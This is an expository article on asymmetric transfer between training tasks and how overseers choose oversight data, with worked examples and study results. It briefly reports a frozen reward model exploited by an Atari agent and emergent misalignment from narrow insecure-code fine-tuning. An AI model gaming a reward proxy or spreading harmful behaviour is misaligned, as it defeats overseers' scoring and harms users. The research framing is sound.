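# One-way generalization in AI training and the choice of oversight data

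## The overseer's choice and what one-way transfer means

One-way generalization is a pattern in machine learning in which training a model on one kind of data improves its behaviour on a second kind, but training on the second kind helps the first less, doesn't help it, or makes it worse. Researchers have reported the pattern between languages, between programming and mathematics, and between types of question about the same scientific papers. It matters for AI oversight because people can judge only part of what a model does. An overseer (whoever supplies the judgements that shape a model) has to choose some tasks to label and hope the improvement spreads to the rest. If improvement spreads more readily in one direction than in the other, that might be a reason to label only one of the two tasks.

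Labels cost money. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys to help train AI systems, $170 to condensed matter physicists and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, puts a fairly small contract for human comparisons of model answers at about $500,000, and expects poor quality to spoil more of the early batches than the later ones.

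Spending more money does not help with some tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can easily judge whether a picture contains a bus, even though a bus is hard to define, but it is hard to judge whether an experiment would reveal a dishonest model, and the experts who get it wrong may all get it wrong in the same way. Training on such judgements teaches a model to produce whatever reviewers approve, including errors. One remedy is scalable oversight, which tries to extend limited human judgement, for example by breaking a hard question into easier parts. The alternative is to train on tasks that people can judge and rely on generalization to tasks they cannot. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports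 no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production, so developers probably rely mostly on generalization for now, whether or not they chose to.

### From labels to behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large body of text. Overseers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the dataset holds good answers for the model to imitate. Many experiments on transfer use LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original model's weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones.

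Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of giving it answers to copy. The model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For some tasks a program can do the scoring, by running tests on code or checking a sum. For most others, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of a person. Lambert traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. Labels, comparisons and demonstrations from an overseer all count as oversight data.

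The training method also affects transfer. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning from human feedback generalizes far better across domains than imitation of written answers. A transfer effect measured under plain fine-tuning may therefore not hold under reinforcement learning.

All these methods face distribution shift, which means that a model's later inputs differ from its training data. A reward model is especially exposed because the model it scores keeps changing and producing new kinds of answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score for the agent went up while the agent's real game score collapsed.

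The same 2018 paper is an early statement of the hope behind the overseer's choice, that a person could give feedback on some of an agent's behaviour and a reward model would generalize from it, so nobody would have to judge every step. Leike and colleagues assumed that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. They proposed starting with simple, narrow tasks and using the agents trained on them to help people judge agents on broader ones. They thought that whether people could provide enough feedback would depend on how well models generalize, and they did not promise that the plan would work.

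Eight years later, Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful. They discuss the hope that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will also improve performance on uncheckable ones. One piece of evidence for this is that models already write well. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people judge writing fairly reliably, so models may simply have had a good training signal for it. If so, good writing is weak evidence that models will do well on tasks people misjudge.

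### Reading a transfer matrix

The source is the distribution a model trains on, and the target is the distribution on which someone measures the effect. The transfer effect is the change in the model's score on the target that training on the source causes, and it can be negative. Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025), in *Donors and Recipients*, compute it as

Δ = 100 × [s(tuned model) − s(starting model)],

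where s is the score on the target, so Δ comes out in percentage points. A transfer matrix is a table of these effects, with sources as rows and targets as columns.

Suppose an overseer wants a model to flag unsupported claims in summaries. Task A uses summaries of news articles, which any careful reader can check. Task B uses summaries of court filings, which take a lawyer. The model starts at 50% on both. The overseer trains one copy on 1,000 labels for A and another copy on 1,000 labels for B, with these (invented) results:

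| Source | Effect on A (news) | Effect on B (court filings) |
|---|---|---|
| A (news) | +20 | +12 |
| B (court filings) | +3 | +18 |

The diagonal entries, +20 and +18, are the gains from each set of labels on its own task. The transfer effects are +12 from A to B and +3 from B to A. A directional asymmetry is a difference between those two effects in size or sign, and here it is 9 points. A donor is a task that improves performance on other tasks when a model trains on it, and a recipient is a task on which performance improves when a model trains on others. A task can be strong in one role and weak in the other. TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, was both the strongest donor and the most fragile recipient among the four tests that Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared.

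### Four patterns

The phrase "A helps B but not the reverse" can cover quite different situations, and one set of experiments contains an example of each. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) had a language model generate eight types of question from 110 neuroscience papers, so that the type of task varied while the subject stayed much the same. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on 94 mixtures of these types. Each mixture held 6,000 examples and left some types out, and they used the scores on the missing types to estimate what training on each type contributed. The multi-hop questions in the table below require combining two pieces of evidence.

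| Pattern | Effect in one direction | Effect in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Both help, unequally | multi-hop questions → causal explanations: +10.71 | causal explanations → multi-hop questions: +2.55 |
| One helps, the reverse does nothing | single-answer multiple choice → definitions: +0.66 | definitions → single-answer multiple choice: +0.10 |
| Opposite signs | definitions → multi-hop questions: +5.27 | multi-hop questions → definitions: −1.24 |
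| Neither helps | single-answer → multiple-answer multiple choice: −0.02 | multiple-answer → single-answer multiple choice: −0.03 |

Each of these figures is the change in accuracy when the named source replaces an average source. An entry near zero therefore means that the source is about as good as average, which doesn't necessarily mean it has no effect.

Which task the overseer should label depends on the pattern of transfer. If training on either task helps the other, labeling the one that transfers less loses part of the gain. If only one task helps the other, labeling the one that doesn't transfer improves only that task. If one direction helps and the other hurts, labeling the wrong task lowers accuracy on the other. For example, adding multi-hop questions to a mixture of fixed size lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.92 percentage points. If neither task helps the other, the overseer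 has to label both or accept weaker performance on the unlabeled one.

In a worse version of that last case, each task harms the other. Training on critiques of research methods lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.72 points, and training on multi-hop questions lowered performance on the critiques by 3.85 points. Siboni and Rostami call the source that lowers a given target most its interferer. The pair is clearly asymmetric, but labeling either task would not help with the other.

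Transfer was clearly asymmetric in 14 of the 28 pairs tested, and in 3 of those the two directions had clearly opposite signs. For the other 14 pairs, the data did not show whether the directions differed.

### What can fake an asymmetry

Differences in headroom, the gap between a model's present score on a target and the best score it could reach there, can make symmetric transfer look asymmetric. Suppose a model scores 90% on one task and 40% on another, and training on either task removes 40% of the model's remaining errors on the other. The proportional effect is the same in both directions, but the stronger task has only 10 points of error left and gains 4, while the weaker one has 60 and gains 24. A transfer matrix in percentage points would show an asymmetry of 20 points.

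Dividing each gain by the headroom corrects this example, but it is not always a safe rule. If 5% of the strong task's answer key is wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, so the true headroom is 5 points. The same 4-point gain is then 80% of the available improvement, compared with 40% for the weak task, which reverses the asymmetry. Headroom also casts some doubt on Siboni and Rostami's one-way example. Their large models scored about 79% on single-answer multiple choice before any fine-tuning, while accuracy on definitions stayed near 30% throughout, so definitions had much more room to improve.

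Unequal amounts of data are easier to spot. If one task has 10,000 labels and the other has 500, the first will usually look like the better donor even if a label from either task helps equally. Dymkiewicz and colleagues guarded against this by using the same underlying questions in all eleven languages and roughly equal training budgets. Siboni and Rostami fixed the total at 6,000 examples, so a source supplies 3,000 in a mixture of two but 1,000 in a mixture of six. They concede that their design cannot fully separate the effect of the source itself from the effect of how much of it the model saw.

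Wrong labels can make a task look like both a poor donor and a poor recipient, because they weaken what it can teach in training and cap the score a model can get on its test. An overseer can hardly avoid this problem, because the task of interest is so often one that people judge badly. The errors can also be systematic. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for flattery among the known biases of human comparisons. A model that learns to write long or flattering answers on one task could score better on another simply because the graders there share the bias, and this would look like a transfer of skill.

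Tests can also differ in difficulty, so a one-point gain on each does not represent the same improvement. A small improvement will raise the score on a test full of items the model almost gets right, but not on a harder test. Siboni and Rostami counted an open answer as correct only if its similarity to a reference answer passed a threshold of 0.85. When they compared mixtures chosen using their measurements with a mixture of everything, two of the eight effects were slightly negative under this rule. Both became positive when they dropped the threshold and averaged the similarities.

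Finally, the model may already have had the skill. Lambert calls this the elicitation view, in which training after the first stage works largely by drawing out abilities the model already had. If a model can do arithmetic but tends to stop before working out the answer, almost any source that breaks the habit will seem to teach arithmetic.

A much larger reported asymmetry combines several of these problems. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on one dataset at a time. Training on code raised its score on school maths problems from 9.78% to 19.18%, while training on maths lowered its score on code from 21.55% to 20.50%. That fall of 1.05 points is 21 answers on a test of 2,000, from a single trained model, so it is probably better read as no effect than as harm. The code score was also harder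 to raise. Training on code itself added only 7.83 points to it, while training on maths added 35.18 points to the maths score.

The gain of 9.40 points in maths is also hard to interpret. Training the model to sort product reviews by sentiment raised its maths score by 4.81 points, more than the 3.64 it gained from a dataset of pure arithmetic. Product reviews do not teach arithmetic, so elicitation is a plausible explanation for that gain. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the code data helped because its answers are about as long as worked maths solutions, while those in the arithmetic dataset are much shorter. It seems fair to conclude that code data helped maths more than maths data helped code in this one model, but whether code taught the model any mathematics is still open.

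Surprisingly, raising the share of negative reviews in the review data from around 20% to 50% cut the resulting model's accuracy on film reviews from 77.15% to 57.80%. Transfer can depend on incidental features of a particular dataset, so an asymmetry between two datasets doesn't necessarily mean there is an asymmetry between their subjects.

### When an asymmetry should change the choice

Even a genuine asymmetry does not settle what to label. Write Δ(A→B) for the effect of A's labels on B, and let w_A and w_B stand for how much the overseer cares about each task. If the budget covers only one of the two, labelling A is the better choice when

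w_A·Δ(A→A) + w_B·Δ(A→B) > w_A·Δ(B→A) + w_B·Δ(B→B).

With equal weights this rearranges to

Δ(A→B) − Δ(B→A) > Δ(B→B) − Δ(A→A).

The left side is the directional asymmetry. The right side is how much more B's labels help B than A's labels help A. In the invented example the asymmetry is 9 and the right side is −2, so the overseer should label news summaries. If only court filings matter, the asymmetry is still 9 but is no longer relevant. Court labels then bring +18 and news labels +12, so the lawyer is worth hiring. The two choices are equally good when court filings matter about 2.8 times as much as news.

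The answer also depends on prices, because the overseer has to compare what the same budget would buy. Suppose 1,000 labels from lawyers cost as much as 10,000 from ordinary readers. If 10,000 news labels would raise the score on court filings by 19 points, and the lawyers' labels would raise it by less, then news labels are the better choice even for an overseer who cares only about court filings.

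The calculation no longer works when nobody can judge B. The overseer then has no useful way to train on B, so the effect from B to A no longer matters, and the choice is between A and other tasks that people can label. The effect from A to B still matters most, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that it cannot be measured directly without a way to grade B. They suggest experimenting on stand-ins, such as tasks that experts can judge and laypeople cannot, or research problems whose answers appeared only after the model's training data ended.

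An overseer who knows that training on A helps B more than training on B helps A still has to find out whether labels for A improve B more than spending the same money on labels for B, which may be poor. If no one can judge B, the overseer also has to decide how far to trust results from tasks people can grade.

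## Why training can transfer one way and not back

An overseer who lacks the resources to test both directions, or who can't grade one of the tasks, has to guess which direction will transfer better. People usually guess that training on a source task will help more if it contains everything the target task depends on than if it leaves part of that out. A small linear model makes this guess precise. Pretrained language models often don't follow this pattern, and the linear model shows some of the reasons.

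### A worked example

Suppose a model has to count the faults in a summary. Let x1 be 1 if the summary contains a false figure and 0 if not, and define x2 the same way for a false quotation. The correct count is y = x1 + x2. The model predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both weights start at zero. In source A, half the summaries contain only a false figure, so their input is (1, 0), and half contain only a false quotation, so their input is (0, 1). In source B, every summary contains only a false figure.

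The mean squared errors are

error on A = ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

error on B = (w1 − 1)².

Gradient descent moves each weight in whichever direction lowers the error. In B, x2 is always zero, so w2 does not affect the error and training never moves it. The weights end at (1, 0). The model makes no errors on B, but on half of A it predicts 0 where the answer is 1, so its error on A is 0.5. Training on A moves the weights to (1, 1), and the model then makes no errors on A or B.

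Both errors were 1 before training, so the labels from B halved the error on A. No number of further labels from B will remove the rest.

A bound on the error holds in one direction only. The density ratio is the probability of an input under one distribution divided by its probability under another. Going from A to B, it is 1 ÷ ½ = 2 for the input (1, 0) and 0 ÷ ½ = 0 for (0, 1). The error on B is an average over B's inputs, and the ratio turns it into an average over A's:

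error on B = Σ B(x)·loss(x) = Σ A(x)·[B(x)/A(x)]·loss(x) ≤ 2 × error on A.

A model with an error of 0.01 on A therefore has an error of at most 0.02 on B, whatever its weights. No finite factor bounds the error in the other direction, because the ratio at (0, 1) is ½ ÷ 0. For example, weights of (1, 1 + k) give no error on B for any k, but they give an error of k²/2 on A, which grows without limit as k increases.

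If 1% of B's summaries contained a false quotation instead, the reverse ratio would be 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, so a bound would exist but be weak. Training on B would eventually correct w2, but the push on that weight would be 50 times weaker than under A. A short training run could therefore leave w2 almost as wrong as if B contained no false quotations.

### The transfer exponent

Density ratios are too strict, because a model can learn the same thing from two sources that share no inputs. If we replace A's inputs with (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), rounded from 1/√2, the new source shares no input with B, so the density ratio is infinite. But the new source has the same error formula as A, and the factor of 2 still holds.

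Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, avoid this problem by comparing errors instead of inputs. They fix a class of predictors and define the excess error E(h) of a predictor h as its error minus the lowest error any predictor in the class can reach. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from source P to target Q if some constant C satisfies

E_Q(h)^ρ ≤ C · E_P(h) for every predictor h in the class.

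The smallest such ρ is the most informative. At ρ = 1, the target error is at most a constant multiple of the source error. With a larger ρ, the target error can be much larger than a small source error. If no finite ρ works, even a perfect score on the source guarantees nothing about the target error. Hanneke and Kpotufe state the inequality for classification, but it also applies to squared error. In the worked example, ρ is 1 from A to B, with C = 2, and infinite from B to A.

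The exponent ρ can differ by direction even when both distributions span the same inputs. In one of their examples, a classifier has to find a cutoff on a line. One distribution spreads its examples evenly, and the other has few near the cutoff. With an exponent of 2, a classifier that misplaces the cutoff by a small distance t misclassifies a fraction of roughly t of the even distribution but only t² of the sparse one. An error rate of 1% on the sparse distribution can then mean about 10% on the even one, while 1% on the even one means about 0.01% on the sparse one. The exponent also affects how many target labels a set of source labels can replace. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, show that n source labels are worth about n^(1/ρ) target labels when both distributions have the same best classifier and similar noise. At ρ = 2, 10,000 source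 labels are worth about 100 target labels.

A symmetric distance can't represent one-way transfer because it is the same in both directions. The Wasserstein distance, for instance, measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one dataset into the other. Similarity between texts is also symmetric. When Siboni and Rostami chose training tasks by their similarity to the target, the selection included the most harmful task in four of eight cases.

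*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives a case in which the exponent fails to distinguish between two transfer problems. The exponent is also a worst case over every predictor in the class, so nobody can realistically compute it for a language model. An overseer may not always need to, because Hanneke and Kpotufe describe a procedure that does not require estimating it. The procedure buys batches of source and target labels in parallel, doubles the spending each round, and stops when either set is good enough. Its cost is close to the lowest possible, provided that unlabelled target data is plentiful and the best classifier is the same for source and target.

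"Train on the broader distribution" is a fair summary of this theory if "broader" means that a model that does well on that distribution must also do well on the other. The broader distribution need not cover more topics or contain more typical examples. Borderline examples can be more useful than representative ones, because ρ can fall below 1 when the source concentrates its examples around the cutoff. At ρ = ½, and without noise, 100 such labels locate the cutoff about as well as 10,000 labels from the target.

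Breadth is only one cause of one-way transfer. Next-word training also depends on the order in which information appears in a text, and a control-theory proof deals specifically with safe behaviour.

### What pretraining changes

The result in the worked example depended heavily on starting the weights at zero. Weights of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 50) all fit B perfectly, and gradient descent ended at (1, 0) only because w2 started at 0.

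Suppose pretraining has left the model with one combined feature, and fine-tuning can change only its strength, c. If the feature is x1 + x2, training on B sets c to 1 and the model also gets A right. If the feature is x1 − x2, training on B still sets c to 1, but the model then predicts −1 for a false quotation. Training on A with x1 − x2 pulls c up and down equally, so c stays at 0.

| What fine-tuning can change | Error on A after training on B | Error on B after training on A |
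|---|---|---|
| Both weights separately | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strength of x1 + x2 | 0 | 0 |
| Strength of x1 − x2 | 2 | 1 |

The error before training is 1 in every case. With the same data and labels, the narrow source can help partly, help completely or do harm, and the broad source can solve B or have no effect on it.

Real fine-tuning falls somewhere between these rows. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) fully analyzes a simplified network. In this network, fine-tuning selects the solution with the lowest total penalty among all those that fit the new data, and features that were useful in pretraining can carry a lower penalty. The size of this reduction depends on the scale of the network's initial weights, and at some settings pretraining has no influence. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer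 ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can also teach a small network a missing feature while keeping its old ones.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, show that how well fine-tuning generalizes can depend heavily on the pretrained model. They pretrained 278 small models on the same statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between cities, using examples with cities only in the Americas or only in the rest of the world, and tested it on questions that mixed the two. Pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Accuracy on the kind of question used in training did not predict accuracy on the mixed ones, since the median model scored 0.89 and most models failed to generalize.

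To test the cause, Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates inside the model, which raised accuracy on mixed questions from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates left it at 0.17. They also tested something close to the broader-source rule by taking models that had never seen a statement linking the two regions and fine-tuning them on those links. Accuracy on the mixed questions stayed at 0.11, within the range of models that had failed to generalize, so a broad source can fail to help when it is added after the original training.

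This seems to conflict with what Siboni and Rostami found in much larger models. Their estimates of which tasks help with which others agreed closely between two model families (a correlation of 0.88) and across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and they conclude that transfer is a property of the data. The two results may be compatible, because large models pretrained on similar text probably acquire similar features, and a ranking of sources can stay the same while the amount of transfer varies. An overseer should still be wary of applying one model's results to another with very different pretraining.

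### How a narrow source can spread widely

The x1 + x2 row of the table is the simplest case of a narrow source transferring widely, and reinforcement learning provides a more extreme one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one geometry problem often improves algebra and number theory. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea beyond mathematics. Training a smaller Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a single prealgebra problem raised its average score across subjects from 6.4 to 29.2, while training on MATH, a standard set of thousands of problems, raised it only to 19.5.

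One problem can't teach a model biology, so most of this gain is probably elicitation of skills the model already had. Placing the solved prealgebra problem in the prompt, without any training, brought the average to 19.4. A single geometry problem raised the biology score from 5.1 to 55.1 but lowered the maths score from 20.4 to 15.5, which is hard to explain as learning mathematics. In the 2025 experiments, a training term that rewards varied output and ignores whether answers are right produced a 27% gain on a maths test. A narrow source can work very well when the model already has the skill, but these results are no evidence that it would work when the model does not.

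Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated questions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this through the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is probably not trustworthy elsewhere. This account fits the otherwise odd finding that the broad misalignment disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code.

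Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 settings. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the misalignment by 52.5% on average. The correlation is somewhat inflated because it uses the best-performing layer and averages questions in groups. Since rewording a prompt also changes the model's internal representation of the training data, the insecure-code finding doesn't show which of the two accounts is right.

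On either account, how far training spreads depends on how the pretrained model represents the examples, including their format and framing. An overseer can't tell that from their topic. Surface features can also mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced a seemingly instant cure for emergent misalignment largely to a difference in response length.

### How a broad source can fail

Widening a source often adds cases that people judge less accurately, and random mistakes make each label less useful. In Hanneke and Kpotufe's formula, n labels from a source at the noisiest end of their scale count as only about √n useful labels for a clean target, even at ρ = 1, so 10,000 labels count as only about 100.

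Systematic mistakes don't average out. Suppose graders miss every false quotation in source A and record 0 faults. A model with separate weights trained on these labels learns (1, 0), the same as if it had trained on B, so the wrong labels neither help it on quotations nor hurt it on figures. A model with the combined feature x1 + x2 settles on c = 0.5, and its error on B is 0.25, where training on B alone would have given 0. The shared feature spreads the graders' mistake as well as the skill. If the graders instead score false quotations at 0.8, the separate-weights model has an error of 0.02 on A, compared with 0.5 after training on B, so slightly biased labels on a neglected area can be much better than none.

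Experiments differ on how much noise reinforcement learning tolerates. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses when 20–30% of labels were wrong, and found no safe level of noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that scores mostly stayed close to the clean result with up to 30% noise, though this varied by model and subject. Both results could reflect a small loss. An overseer could reasonably accept moderate noise to get cases that no clean source contains, but probably not to get more of what the clean source already has.

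### How a shared budget can reverse the sign

A fixed training budget can make a useful source look harmful, because every example added pushes another out. Suppose a training set holds 6,000 causal explanations, and the overseer considers replacing half of them. These (invented) figures are the points gained per 1,000 examples:

| Source | Gain on multi-hop questions | Gain on definitions |
|---|---|---|
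| Causal explanations | 1 | 2 |
| Definitions | 2 | not used |
| Multi-hop questions | not used | 0.5 |

Swapping in 3,000 definitions raises the multi-hop gain from 6 points to 9, but swapping in 3,000 multi-hop questions lowers the definitions gain from 12 points to 7.5, even though every example in the table helps.

Siboni and Rostami measured opposite signs between definitions and multi-hop questions, which could have arisen this way. They prove that no fit to data like theirs can separate the effect of adding a particular source from the effect of having more sources in the mixture.

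Displacement doesn't explain their largest effects well, though. Qwen3-32B scored 20% on multi-hop questions before fine-tuning and 22% after training on all seven other tasks. Dropping critiques and two other tasks raised the score to 34%. If the dropped tasks had only taken up room, the increase from a 2-point gain to a 14-point gain would have had to come from 75% more examples of each remaining task. It seems more likely that training on critiques lowered the score. A source can also do harm when it isn't competing with others for space. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on maths alone raised a model's puzzle scores from 9.07 to as much as 24.08 but lowered its coding scores.

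An overseer can test whether a suspect source is harmful or only displaces better data by adding it without removing anything else. If the target score still falls, the source is harmful. If the score holds or rises, the problem was only displacement, and a larger budget would solve it.

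## Measuring transfer in both directions

Adding a suspect source without removing anything else tests one source against one target. An overseer who is choosing among several tasks needs the effect of each task on all the others, and that takes a larger experiment. The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the starting model, the training budget and the scoring rule.
2. Train a separate copy of the model on each source.
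3. Score every copy on every target, including the task it trained on.
4. Subtract the starting model's score on each target.
5. Repeat the training with different random seeds, which set chance details of a run such as the order of the examples.
6. For each pair of tasks, subtract the effect in one direction from the effect in the other, and check whether the difference is larger than the noise.

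Each trained copy fills a whole row of the transfer matrix, so the number of runs grows with the number of tasks, not the number of pairs. Eight tasks with three seeds each take 24 runs and give 56 transfer effects. Dymkiewicz and colleagues filled their grid of tasks and languages this way, with one source per run and three seeds.

The budget in step 1 includes the length of training, which can determine whether training appears to help or harm. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on worked maths solutions and scoring it on other subjects during training. On several tests, including coding, science and instruction-following, the score first dipped, then recovered and passed the starting model's. A researcher who stopped early would have recorded only the harm. Scoring each copy at several points in training guards against this mistake and takes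 little extra work.

Scoring each copy on the task it was trained on shows how easily training improves that task's score. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on knowledge-heavy reasoning improved maths and code, but reinforcement learning on maths or code did not improve knowledge-heavy reasoning. However, the models trained on knowledge-heavy reasoning gained more on maths (21.40%) and code (12.16%) than on knowledge-heavy tasks. The maths and code tests may have been easier to improve on, in which case the asymmetry is weak evidence about what models learn from each subject.

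Step 4 matters whenever two targets start from different scores. Krishna and colleagues trained one copy of a model on film reviews and another on product reviews. Training on film reviews raised the score on product reviews from 63.55% to 85.55%, a gain of 22.00 points. Training on product reviews raised the score on film reviews from 51.45% to 77.15%, a gain of 25.70 points. Product reviews therefore transferred better, although comparing only the final scores would favor film reviews.

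Each of those gains comes from a single run, so neither ordering is firm. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. To detect a difference of Δ points between two training recipes with 90% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, they calculate that each recipe needs about

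n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The same formula works for a directional asymmetry if both targets are about equally noisy, because the starting model's scores carry no training noise. At σ = 4.4, an asymmetry of 9 points takes about five runs per source and one of 3 points takes about 45. At σ = 1, three runs per source are enough for the 3-point asymmetry.

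The 4.4 figure comes from three runs, one of which went badly wrong, so it would be unwise to rely on it as a general figure. However, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a similar figure on one language-understanding test, with a variance of 18.22 over five seeds, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

### Earlier maps of transfer between tasks

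Researchers have drawn directed maps of this kind since at least 2018, though they have defined "A helps B" in different ways. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) mapped 26 computer-vision tasks, using the same 4 million indoor images for each so that differences between images would not be mistaken for differences between tasks. The researchers trained a network on each source task, froze it, and then trained a small additional network to perform another task using the frozen network's internal representation.

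Errors on different vision tasks come in different units, so Zamir and colleagues compared sources by rank. For each target, they measured the share of test images on which one source did better than another. They had expected depth estimation to transfer well to surface-angle estimation, because the angle can be calculated from changes in depth, but transfer worked better in the opposite direction. Ranking avoids the problem of units but hides harm, because the best of several harmful sources still ranks first.

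In *TaskWeb*, Kim, Asai and colleagues (2023) ran about 25,000 transfers among 22 language tasks, with eight seeds each. They trained a model on a source task, then on 1,000 examples of a target task, and compared it with a model trained only on those 1,000 examples. The effect on the target had the same sign in both directions for only 97 of 210 task pairs. They also found that if A helps B and B helps C, A usually helps C, which could save some experiments.

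*Skill-it!* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test. It counts A as helping B only if a model learns B at least as fast from an equal mixture of A and B as from the same total amount of B alone. Data from A must therefore help at least as much as the data from B it replaces. Some tasks pass easily. For example, a model trained on equal parts of Spanish question writing and three related tasks reached a 4.1% lower loss on Spanish question writing than a model trained only on that task, although it saw a quarter as much Spanish question-writing data.

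The number of links in such a map depends heavily on how researchers divide the data. Chen and colleagues found links in 97.4% of possible pairs when they divided one dataset by type of instruction, and in 3.9% when they divided a collection of legal texts by source. A map with almost every possible link, or almost none, is of little use for choosing data.

Neither of these language-task definitions fits an overseer who can't label B at all, because both involve training on B. The closest match is a less compute-intensive approximation that Chen and colleagues use for such targets, in which they train briefly on A alone and check whether the loss on B falls. Results may also depend on whether the model is trained on the tasks in turn or together. *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2019) found notable differences between the vision tasks that transfer well to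 each other and those that benefit from joint training.

### Eight tasks from one set of papers

Different language tasks usually come from different datasets, so a transfer effect may reflect the subject matter as much as the task. Siboni and Rostami avoided much of this problem by generating all their tasks from the same neuroscience papers, although the passages behind different tasks only partly overlap. The eight tasks were definitions, causal explanations, multi-hop questions, critiques of research methods, two kinds of multiple choice, filling in blanks and matching terms to definitions. They trained on the 88 oldest papers and tested on 14,618 questions from the 22 newest.

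The study took 751 fine-tuning runs. Of these, 282 produced three main maps, one for Qwen3-32B, one for Mistral-24B, and one for Qwen3-32B on a second corpus of 951 abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. The rest tested predictions, model sizes, rival selection methods, training order and sensitivity to random initialization.

The design departs from the basic procedure in one important way. Each run split its 6,000 examples equally among one to six sources and left out the target. For each target T, Siboni and Rostami then fitted

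y_T(M) = μ_T + Σ β(S→T) × z_S + error,

where y_T(M) is the accuracy on T after training on mixture M, μ_T is a constant for that target, and z_S is 1 if source S is in the mixture and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient β(S→T) estimates how much accuracy on T changes when S joins the mixture and the total stays at 6,000 examples.

They centred these coefficients by subtracting the average coefficient for each target. On Qwen3-32B, for example, adding an average source lowered accuracy on definitions by 0.68 points, so the 1.92-point loss from adding multi-hop questions becomes a centred loss of 1.24. Centring makes different targets easier to compare, but it can give a useful source a negative coefficient if the other sources are more useful on average.

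Siboni and Rostami ran each mixture in the main maps with only one seed, but every source appears in many mixtures, so the noise of single runs partly averages out. The additive formula also fits fairly well. When they predicted each mixture from the others, it accounted for 77% of the variation in accuracy within targets on Qwen3-32B and 75% on Mistral-24B, compared with 11% and less than 1% for the number of sources alone. Adding a term for every pair of sources raised the formula's figures to 84% and 85%, so sources do interact, but one number per source already accounts for most of the variation.

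To test for asymmetry, they refitted the formula on many random resamples of the mixtures. They counted a pair as asymmetric if the range holding the middle 95% of the estimated differences between its two directions excluded zero. The table gives the results out of 28 pairs.

| Model and corpus | Directions differ | Opposite signs, by best estimate | Opposite signs, both ranges exclude zero |
|---|---|---|---|
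| Qwen3-32B, neuroscience | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Mistral-24B, neuroscience | 13 | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, immunotherapy | 9 | 10 | 0 |

If transfer were symmetric, chance alone would put one or two pairs in the first column, so the asymmetry is almost certainly real. The pair of definitions and multi-hop questions is one of the three clear reversals on Qwen3-32B. The gain from definitions to multi-hop questions ranged from 3.55 to 6.84 points, and the loss in the other direction ranged from 0.75 to 1.68 points.

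The last two columns show how many apparent reversals disappear under a stricter test. Kim and colleagues counted signs without such a test, so some of their 113 reversals are probably near-zero effects that happened to have opposite signs.

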